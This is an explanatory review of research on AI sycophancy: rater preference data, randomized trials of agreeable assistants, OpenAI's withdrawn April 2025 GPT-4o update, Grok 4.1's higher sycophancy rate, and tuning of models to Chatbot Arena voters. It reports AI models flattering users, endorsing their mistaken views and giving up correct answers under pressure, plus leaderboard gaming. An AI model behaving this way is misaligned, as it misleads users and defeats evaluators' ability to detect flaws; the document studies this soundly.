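agreement margin = share of comparisons where the preferred answer agrees more − share where it agrees less.

In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. The other 39.6% were ties.

| Agreement margin, in percentage points | Anthropic's crowdworkers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
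|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid claims about the user's actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested claims about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Unverifiable claims about the user's actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

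Ties explain part of the difference between groups, because they make up 70% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in Anthropic's data, 59% on Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The equal rates among Anthropic's paid crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's unpaid visitors support the idea that a bias can carry over from one rater pool to another, but the Community Alignment result shows that it doesn't always do so.

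Much of this preference is reasonable, since people should favor agreement with valid claims. Raters also disliked answers that wrongly corrected the user. On Chatbot Arena, only the rejected answer challenged the user inappropriately in 6.3% of comparisons, while only the preferred answer did so in 2.2%.

Unwarranted agreement is the better test. When only one of two answers agreed inappropriately, people preferred that answer 58% of the time in Anthropic's data, 55% on Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Raters who recognized the fault and cared about it should have chosen that answer much less than half the time, unless it was better in other ways. So the Community Alignment annotators seem neither to reward nor to penalize unwarranted agreement. If a model became more sycophantic in training, evaluators like these might report no change when the developer needs them to report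 a decline.

### Where the averages mislead

The two groups differ most on invalid moral and interpersonal claims, where the margin is +23.4 on Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report a category when it has more than 100 comparisons. With only 100, each margin would be uncertain by more than 10 points in either direction, so the true margin in Community Alignment could easily be slightly positive. The 26-point difference between the two groups is less likely to be due to chance.

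Across other categories, Chatbot Arena users don't consistently want flattery, nor do Community Alignment annotators consistently reject it. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5 on Chatbot Arena, +4.1 in Community Alignment and +6.7 in Anthropic's data. People who invite correction may really want it, even on a site where voters otherwise lean toward agreement.

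The American annotators in Community Alignment also preferred more agreeable answers to invalid factual claims, by 10.1 points across 375 comparisons. On contested beliefs that users held about themselves, they preferred less agreeable answers by 14.2 points. An average near zero can therefore combine a preference for agreement on some subjects with a dislike of it on others. A developer who recruited these annotators because of their overall average might still get evaluators who favor agreeable answers when the user is wrong about the facts.

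### How far to trust the grader

Meta collected Community Alignment, and three people worked on both that dataset and the study in which it ranks best. But Community Alignment also had the smallest margin when Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded many of the comparisons, at 1.5 and 3.4 points. The margins for the other two groups ranged from 7.1 to 10.6 points across the three graders. Whether Anthropic's crowdworkers or Chatbot Arena users had the larger margin depended on the grader, so the difference between those two groups means little.

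The graders often disagreed about individual answers. Any two graders gave the same verdict only 54% to 61% of the time on which of two answers agreed more, or whether they tied, and 71% to 78% of the time on whether an answer contained unwarranted agreement. Two graders that are each right 92% of the time can disagree on at most 16% of answers, but every pair here disagreed on at least 22%. So at least two of the three must be less accurate on these records than the default grader was in the 299-answer test.

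Random grading mistakes would mostly pull the margins toward zero and the 58%, 55% and 50% figures toward 50%. Real preferences may therefore be stronger than they look, and the Community Alignment annotators may penalize unwarranted agreement a little more than the even split suggests.

Mistakes that the grader shares with the raters are more serious. These records have no answer key, so the grader decides which claims are valid. If a false claim is plausible enough to fool both, the grader will count agreement with it as warranted. Using several graders may not help, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that AI models can miss the same factual errors. The study is therefore most informative about false claims that current AI models can recognize, and least informative about persuasive ones.

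### Why nationality can't explain the difference

The five countries may not explain Community Alignment's result, because the margin was even smaller, at 0.7 points, in the English-language part. Nationality is also a crude guide to what people want from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that people within each country differed widely in the values they preferred in answers.

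The prompts differed too. About 37% of the Community Alignment examples contained a claim about what the user is like, compared with 13% in Anthropic's data and 10% on Chatbot Arena. Factual claims appeared in 59%, compared with 92% and 86%. The difference in prompts can't fully explain Community Alignment's smaller margin, because its margin was also smaller than those of the other two groups within every category in the table.

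The raters' role may matter more. A Chatbot Arena user can vote for whichever answer they like. Meta asked its annotators to hold conversations guided by values, which may have led them to think harder about what a good answer should do. They were also trained and paid by the hour, so they had less reason to rush.

There is good evidence that the choice of answers shown to raters matters. On Chatbot Arena, the two answers usually come from different models, and a stronger model may be both more accurate and more agreeable. The agreement margins don't adjust for this. A similar adjustment greatly reduced the apparent preference for sycophancy in Prolific's HUMAINE votes. In Community Alignment, one model wrote all the answers to a prompt, mostly under an instruction to represent diverse values. These answers may recommend different things but agree with the user to the same degree, which would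 explain the many ties.

Zhang and colleagues introduced that instruction because ordinary sampling gave people too little choice. When they sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets had no answer reflecting one of two kinds of values, either traditional values or values that emphasize economic and physical security. People who wanted such an answer couldn't choose one. The same applies to sycophancy, because if every available answer flatters the user, the records can't show that a rater hates flattery.

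*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compares Community Alignment with PRISM, the dataset with the question about South Africa's president. Annotators for both datasets received the same instructions. But PRISM's answers, which came from 21 models, differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with a sensitive question, while Community Alignment's differed in content. The two sets of records can therefore show different preferences even if the raters have the same ones. To isolate the effect of the raters, researchers would have to give several groups the same prompts, answers and instructions.

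### Warmth is harder to judge

In *ELEPHANT*, a study of more personal conversations, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured social sycophancy, which they define as excessive protection of the user's self-image. An answer can protect it by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct advice or accepting a doubtful premise. Across four preference datasets, they also found that preferred answers were more sycophantic in this sense than rejected ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant but small.

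An earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly what raters preferred across 1,404 requests for advice from the PRISM, UltraFeedback and LMSys datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Accepting the framing is probably the measure closest to unwarranted agreement. Raters didn't favor it, but there is no sign that they penalized it either, much like the annotators in Community Alignment. UltraFeedback consists of AI judgments, so the result isn't purely about human raters.

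The ELEPHANT measures also don't reliably separate sycophancy from kindness. The AI graders agreed with human labels at least 83% of the time, but those labels recorded whether an answer validated the user's feelings, not whether it should have. Cheng and colleagues note that the right amount of validation depends on context and culture. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a different sycophancy test, tested deliberately cold replies. These replies passed all three ELEPHANT graders, but most failed a separate check for an appropriate amount of validation. A small preference for answers with high ELEPHANT scores may therefore be partly a preference for ordinary warmth.

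### General and local biases

Movva and colleagues looked for preferences without deciding in advance what to measure. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reduces the difference between two answers to a few features, on each of seven datasets. An AI model then described each feature in words, and they estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so their results concern taste more than accuracy.

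People consistently preferred direct, relevant answers, and they liked headings and lists better than plain paragraphs. In Community Alignment, directness raised an answer's predicted chance of winning by 36 percentage points, and using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Structured formatting added 19 points on Chatbot Arena. So a new pool of raters is unlikely to object if training makes every answer a bulleted list, although individuals might. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment annotators prefer paragraphs.

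A preference for confident answers seems fairly general across groups when the answers give information, but not when they give opinions. Anthropic's crowdworkers marked down answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question by 14 points, which fits the earlier experiments on hedging. Reddit users, whose votes on other people's comments make up another dataset, favored unqualified answers by 8 points. But PRISM's participants, who often discussed subjects like abortion and religion, marked down definitive opinions by 8 points. They also disliked a model refusing to give any opinion on such subjects.

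Some preferences reversed between groups. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it with Anthropic's crowdworkers. On Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, often because the other answer complied with a toxic request. With Anthropic's crowdworkers, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Reddit users favored answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, while Community Alignment annotators disliked them.

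Community Alignment annotators also had a 12-point preference for optimistic answers that omitted criticism. This is consistent with their small agreement margin, because an answer can be optimistic about a subject without endorsing the user's beliefs. The preference suggests that the annotators might overlook excessive positivity that doesn't involve agreeing with the user.

Correlations like these can be misleading. The same annotators marked answers down by 34 points when they emphasized sustainability, but Movva and colleagues think this was mostly because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A reward model could still learn to avoid the subject altogether. Similarly, a reward model trained on examples where agreement was warranted could learn to reward agreement in general, though new evaluators might well notice the result.

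A preference for agreement falls between the general and the local biases. It is positive on average in all three groups that Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied and in the HUMAINE votes, but its strength depends heavily on the group, the subject and the choice of answers. It also explains only part of models' sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. But evaluators still have to notice sycophancy that a model learned earlier, and raters who are indifferent to unwarranted agreement are unlikely to do so.

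## Randomized studies of people using agreeable assistants

In preference records, the more agreeable of two answers may also be the better one in other ways. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by assigning people at random to a more or less agreeable assistant. The users in these trials also evaluate the assistant. They know what they wanted from the conversation, but they have a motive to approve of an assistant that takes their side.

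### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants read a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose four cases in which the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either defended or criticized what they had done. In the third experiment, participants had an eight-round chat with a version of GPT-4o about a real conflict from their own lives.

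The table compares people who got the agreeable assistant with people who got the critical one.

| | Dilemma, tone of reply varied (804 people) | Dilemma, stated source varied (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

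In the first and third experiments, participants also trusted the agreeable assistant 6% to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologized or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants rated the supposed AI lower, but agreement swayed them just as much, so general distrust of AI didn't protect them.

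A 9% difference is modest. In the live chats, it was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The reported confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings, so a random user of the agreeable assistant would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time.

It is also unclear how much of this preference was a mistake. In the dilemma experiments, participants favored a reply that contradicted the forum's verdict, which is some evidence of misjudgment. The live chats had no such verdict. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical assistant was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to rate it lower. None of the experiments included a neutral assistant,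 because people often took neutral replies as approval.

Participants' descriptions of the assistants are better evidence of error. They called the agreeable assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the critical one, although the researchers had told the agreeable one to take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics, with 3,285 participants, in which people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made people's views more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations mainly because of validation. If that is right, people were misled mostly by something other than what they liked, and an assistant could in principle validate users while giving both sides of the evidence.

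### A choice of three assistants

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral assistant. In one experiment, 500 people in the United States described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three versions of GPT-4o. One affirmed the user's views, one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned the user's reasoning. The assistants appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with the same instructions about tone.

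When asked which of the three assistants they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two. People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best. They were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and less likely than people who chose the challenging assistant to say that their choice gave the most objective advice.

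Most of these people therefore don't seem to have mistaken agreement for expertise. Another experiment by the same team supports this. Its 391 participants rated the sycophantic assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support and for making them feel valued, but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives. A developer who asked only which assistant people preferred would miss that distinction. But similar ratings for advice don't show that participants noticed any faults in it. In their longer trial, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people.

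That trial lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, some of whom used no assistant. The others had 12 conversations each, mostly about doing something possibly unwise, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. Users of the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral one did, and they felt increasingly understood. But they also ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, and their ratings of the conversations did not reflect this.

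The neutral comparison also casts some doubt on the size of the harm in the conflict experiments. In a further study with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral assistant. These measures differ from willingness to apologize, but part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the critical assistant making people more contrite rather than the agreeable one making them less so.

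### Accuracy and approval

Because personal advice rarely has a right answer, Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured accuracy separately. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini four personalities: the default, an accuracy-focused version, and two sycophantic versions, one stronger than the other. All four scored 53% to 54% on a general knowledge test. They then asked each version TruthfulQA questions while a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another part of the study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the four versions and rated it on five-point scales.

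| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Respect, in points above the accuracy-focused version | Satisfaction, in points above the accuracy-focused version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.81 | 0.52 |

People also trusted the accuracy-focused version about half a point less than the default. But making the assistant more sycophantic than the default did not raise its ratings. The default was already quite agreeable, choosing the user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on tests where 50% is neutral. Training on ratings like these would do little to make the default more sycophantic. But if it became more sycophantic for some other reason, the ratings would not alert the developer, because people rated an assistant that gave up nearly all its correct answers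 about as highly as the default. With only about 50 people per version, though, the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

Naveed and Fain point out a more basic limitation: the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks. Participants discussed whether a four-day workweek should be standard, whether social media needs stricter moderation, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics. They never saw an assistant abandon a correct answer. The personalities differed in tone as well as in how much they agreed, so people may have disliked the way the accuracy-focused version disagreed. The experiment shows that an assistant built to resist pressure can be less popular, but not that people knowingly or unknowingly preferred the other versions' wrong answers.

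Candor also did not produce better work in a second study, in which 198 people revised two emails with feedback from one of the four versions. The emails improved by an average of about 0.3 points out of 5 on an AI grader's scale, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions. For an easy task like this one, users may lose very little by choosing the assistant they find more pleasant.

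*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured performance and approval in the same task and found a large difference in performance. Each of 24 students tried to fix two faulty machine-learning programs, one with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and one with a chatbot that corrected them. The researchers had planted four errors in each program, so they knew how much it could improve. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

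The students nevertheless rated both chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, 7 of the 24 described a difference related to agreement, 5 noticed some other difference, such as formatting, and 12 noticed no difference. Knowing more about machine learning didn't make students more likely to notice. Several thought they had asked worse questions. One who did badly with the sycophantic chatbot blamed their own irrelevant or uninformed questions, and another thought it had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked for any.

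With so few students, moderate differences in the ratings could have gone undetected, and the researchers had deliberately made the two chatbots as different as possible in how they handled misconceptions. The students did rate the correcting chatbot higher for offering alternative ideas and for how much they thought they had improved, although their helpfulness ratings didn't reveal a difference.

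Sycophancy can also mislead people without any false statements. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) treats sycophancy as biased selection of the evidence people see. Its participants tried to work out the rule behind sequences of numbers. An assistant that offers only examples fitting the user's guess can be correct every time and still leave out the examples that would refute that guess. The 105 people who worked with an ordinary GPT model, not instructed to be sycophantic, became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds, though individual changes varied widely.

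### When sycophancy lowers trust

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reports the clearest contrary result. One hundred participants answered three factual questions, such as which month Napoleon died in. They guessed first, then consulted either ordinary ChatGPT or a version designed to agree with them. After the first question, they could stop using it. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, 94% used the model and followed its answers throughout, compared with 58% in the sycophantic group.

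These participants wanted a fact, and the assistant repeated their own guess, which is much easier to recognize than one-sided advice about a quarrel. Carro also showed half of each group the correct answers as they went along. In the sycophantic group, self-reported trust fell significantly only among people who saw the answers. Of those who did not see them, 16 followed the model on all three questions, but 15 of the 16 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate. Continued use can therefore overstate how satisfied users are.

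Carro acknowledges that the sycophancy was highly exaggerated. Carro also excluded participants whose sycophantic model gave accurate answers instead of agreeing with them, which made the sycophancy even more blatant. So the experiment shows that people can reject crude sycophancy on factual questions, but not how they respond when it is subtle.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested whether an assistant's tone reveals its sycophancy. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with GPT-4o, which either adopted the participant's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and either praised the participant or stayed neutral in tone. Among participants who were praised, those whose assistant adopted their opinion rated it less authentic than those whose assistant presented both sides (3.55 versus 4.03 out of 7). With a neutral tone, the effect reversed (4.09 versus 3.71).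 In their statistical model, these differences were linked to matching differences in trust.

The evidence is fairly weak, because the reversal was only just statistically significant and participants hardly noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising assistants 4.97 for friendliness and the neutral ones 4.81. The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which also varied tone, had a similar result, though it was borderline too. Their estimates imply that agreement raised people's trust in the assistant's integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was impersonal, and hardly at all when it was warm and chatty.

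*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire that helps explain why flattery might backfire when agreement doesn't. People read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on a range of qualities. Their answers separated sycophancy into three components: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's viewpoint without questioning it), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation). The table gives each component's correlation with other judgments of the chatbot, in samples of 291 and 295 people.

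| Component | Trust | Quality of information | Wish to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |
| Obsequiousness | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Uncritical agreement | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |

People liked enthusiasm and disliked groveling, but whether the chatbot ever disagreed with the user was almost unrelated to how much they trusted it. The Community Alignment annotators were similarly indifferent. The correlations don't establish causes, since someone who distrusts a chatbot for another reason may be quicker to call it eager to please. The raters were also reading other people's conversations, and might have reacted differently if the chatbot had been agreeing with the raters themselves.

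If users do react this way, their ratings will discourage the visible part of sycophancy but not the harmful part. Training on those ratings might produce a model that no longer flatters users but still endorses their bad plans. That could make matters worse, because flattery serves as a warning. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study said they take an overly agreeable tone as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

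In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found that users check for sycophancy by comparing answers across platforms or testing whether a chatbot stays consistent. Someone who rates a single conversation usually does neither. Some users in these discussions who are isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately look for affirmation. A high rating from them isn't necessarily a mistake, because it may accurately report that they got it.

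### Different people on the same platform

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the preference for agreeable replies depended on age, gender, personality, familiarity with AI and other traits. Some traits affected ratings in general, but none significantly changed how much higher people rated replies that agreed with them. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise found no significant role for participants' own agreeableness, the strength of their social ties or their prior trust in AI. A developer probably can't solve the problem by picking raters with a particular personality.

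These tests can still miss moderate differences. In the live chats, agreement raised rated quality by 0.46 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2. Comparing the effect between two equal halves of the sample, such as older and younger people, doubles the margin to about 0.4. Agreement could therefore have raised ratings by 0.65 points in one half and 0.27 in the other without the difference being statistically significant.

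Participants with varied traits can still come from the same rater pool. Cheng, Ibrahim, Naveed, Sun, Carro, Rehani and their colleagues all recruited through Prolific, mostly in the United States, and paid people for taking part, not for judging correctly. The participants varied in age and temperament, but they worked under similar conditions and, within each study, received the same instructions. The results are good evidence that another Prolific sample would also favor an agreeable assistant. They are much weaker evidence about professional evaluators with detailed guidelines, or about people in countries with different norms for giving advice. To find out whether those groups would favor one too, researchers would have to run the same trial with several pools, including some whose members lose money when they approve bad advice.

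## What happened in deployed chatbots and public rankings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers both the training and the pre-launch tests, so it offers a rare look at how a developer's checks can fail together.

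### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

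The checks before launch differed in how much they had in common with the new reward.

| Check | Connection to the thumbs reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Small test with ChatGPT users | Same kind of user, and partly the same buttons | Users seemed to like the model |
| Tests on fixed sets of prompts | Apparently separate, but none measured sycophancy | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Apparently separate, but mostly about malicious users | Did not block the launch |
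| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Separate people, who judged by OpenAI's own principles | Some said the model felt "slightly off" |

The users in the small test were held-out evaluators, since they judged the finished model, but they came from the same population as the training raters and had no more information or reason to look for faults. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model, which are different measures of the same people's satisfaction.

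A rise in approval is ambiguous when nobody knows which answers are bad. Suppose that users approve 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and that a third of answers are bad. Overall approval is then 70%. If an update raises it to 74%, the share of bad answers may have fallen to 27%, or it may have risen to 40% while users' approval of bad answers rose from 30% to 50%. These numbers are invented because OpenAI gave none. Ratings from more users would make the 74% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

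The expert testers were the most independent evaluators. They knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, and spent a lot of time with each new model. Yet they didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against good numbers, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users. Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that models often feel odd during development and that it is hard to say why. It is also hard to judge how much weight the testers' warning deserved without knowing how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

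The episode fits the thesis that new evaluators can miss a flaw because they share the raters' bias, but it isn't a clean test. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data, and users in the small test may have liked those changes and not the flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Lambert wonders whether the new model was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate.

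People did catch the problem after launch. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. Lambert describes a "huge backlash", and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI thanks the people who spoke up.

So the population whose feedback had looked favorable also included many people who recognized sycophancy and objected to it. With 500 million weekly ChatGPT users at the time, even a small minority could produce many complaints. They could also compare notes in public and describe what was wrong, which they couldn't do with a thumbs-down button. It isn't clear whether average ratings fell too.

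Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a longtime RLHF researcher, suggesting that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. If so, an evaluator who rates other people's conversations would be a better check on sycophancy. But such an evaluator, like InstructGPT's labelers, knows less about what the user wanted.

### What developers measure now

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over a model's behavior on qualitative evidence alone, even when user tests look good. It planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let volunteers try some models early. Volunteers can explain their objections, but they may like the product more than most users do.

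OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophancy was less common by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grader produced the training and evaluation scores, the model may partly have learned to get good scores from that grader. The live results make it less likely that the improvement is limited to the test conversations, but they don't rule out sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

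OpenAI did check another AI grader, which looks for factual errors, against people's judgments. The two agreed on 75% of claims. When OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people had. Agreement with people is therefore a poor standard for a grader that may be better than they are, so someone has to check the disagreements to see which was right.

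OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* covers an update from October 2025 and adds a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. More than 170 mental health experts helped with the update. OpenAI says the update reduced inadequate responses by 65% to 80%. AI models grade these tests too.

A developer can also measure sycophancy, find that it has increased, and release the model anyway. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a test in which the user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. The sycophancy rate was 0.07 for Grok 4, but 0.19 for Grok 4.1 when it reasoned before answering and 0.23 when it didn't. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Hails Major Leap Forward With Grok 4.1 Update* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind comparisons with its predecessor on live traffic in the two weeks before the announcement.

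The win rate in those comparisons, presumably judged by users, did not reveal the increase that the test with known answers detected. Users did not necessarily prefer wrong answers. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* notes that Grok 4.1 also did very well on tests of empathy and creative writing, and many voters may never have suggested a wrong answer to it. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) lists sycophancy among the harmful tendencies that xAI uses an AI judge to penalize in training.

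### Chatbot Arena as a test and a target

Votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, determine a public ranking that developers often advertise. The ranking's scores use the same formula as reward models, so the difference between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French counterpart to Arena, explains this scale.

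In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on a public chatbot ranking. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The ranking's operators published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

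The operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and Meta had labeled this one experimental (heise, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*).

The contrast suggests that a developer can tune a model to appeal to Arena's voters. It doesn't show how much of the appeal was superficial, because the two versions may also have differed in substance. Neighboring models often have similar scores, so a gap of 30 places may be smaller than it looks.

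*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined what developers can gain from access to the Arena. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could choose to publish only their best result.

Picking the version with the highest of several scores inflates the result, because that version was usually lucky in its votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Arena replied that the difference was within the margin of error. It estimated that picking the best of 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of matches against an otherwise equal model, and noted that fresh votes would eliminate this advantage.

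Arena is right that fresh votes correct for lucky scores, but they don't remove a bias that old and new voters share. If a developer picks the version with the most emoticons because voters like emoticons, new voters will favor it too. Arena's claim that any substantial gain must come from a better model is true only if "better" means more popular with its voters.

The Arena also supplies training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of its data, because their models appeared so often. Some test questions also recur, with 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January 2025.

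To measure the benefit of Arena data, the team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They then used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users.

| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
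|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the Arena. Arena rightly objects that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the real ranking. Flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the gain was superficial, because practice with users' requests could make a model better at answering them without teaching it new facts. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's performance on an Arena-like test without improving its MMLU score.

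### Adjusting votes for style

The ranking's operators have tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group that ran the Arena at the time, added four features to the usual formula: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The adjusted formula is

chance that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

β is a model's strength, z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and γ is the estimated effect of that feature on votes. For length, z is a rescaled version of

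(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

An extra 20 tokens matter a lot when the other answer has 20 tokens, but hardly at all when it has 500. The adjusted ranking uses only β to estimate which model people would prefer if all models wrote in the same style.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the other features ranged from 0.019 to 0.031. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win an otherwise even match 56% of the time. The adjustment moved some models a long way in the overall ranking, which allows ties.

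| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
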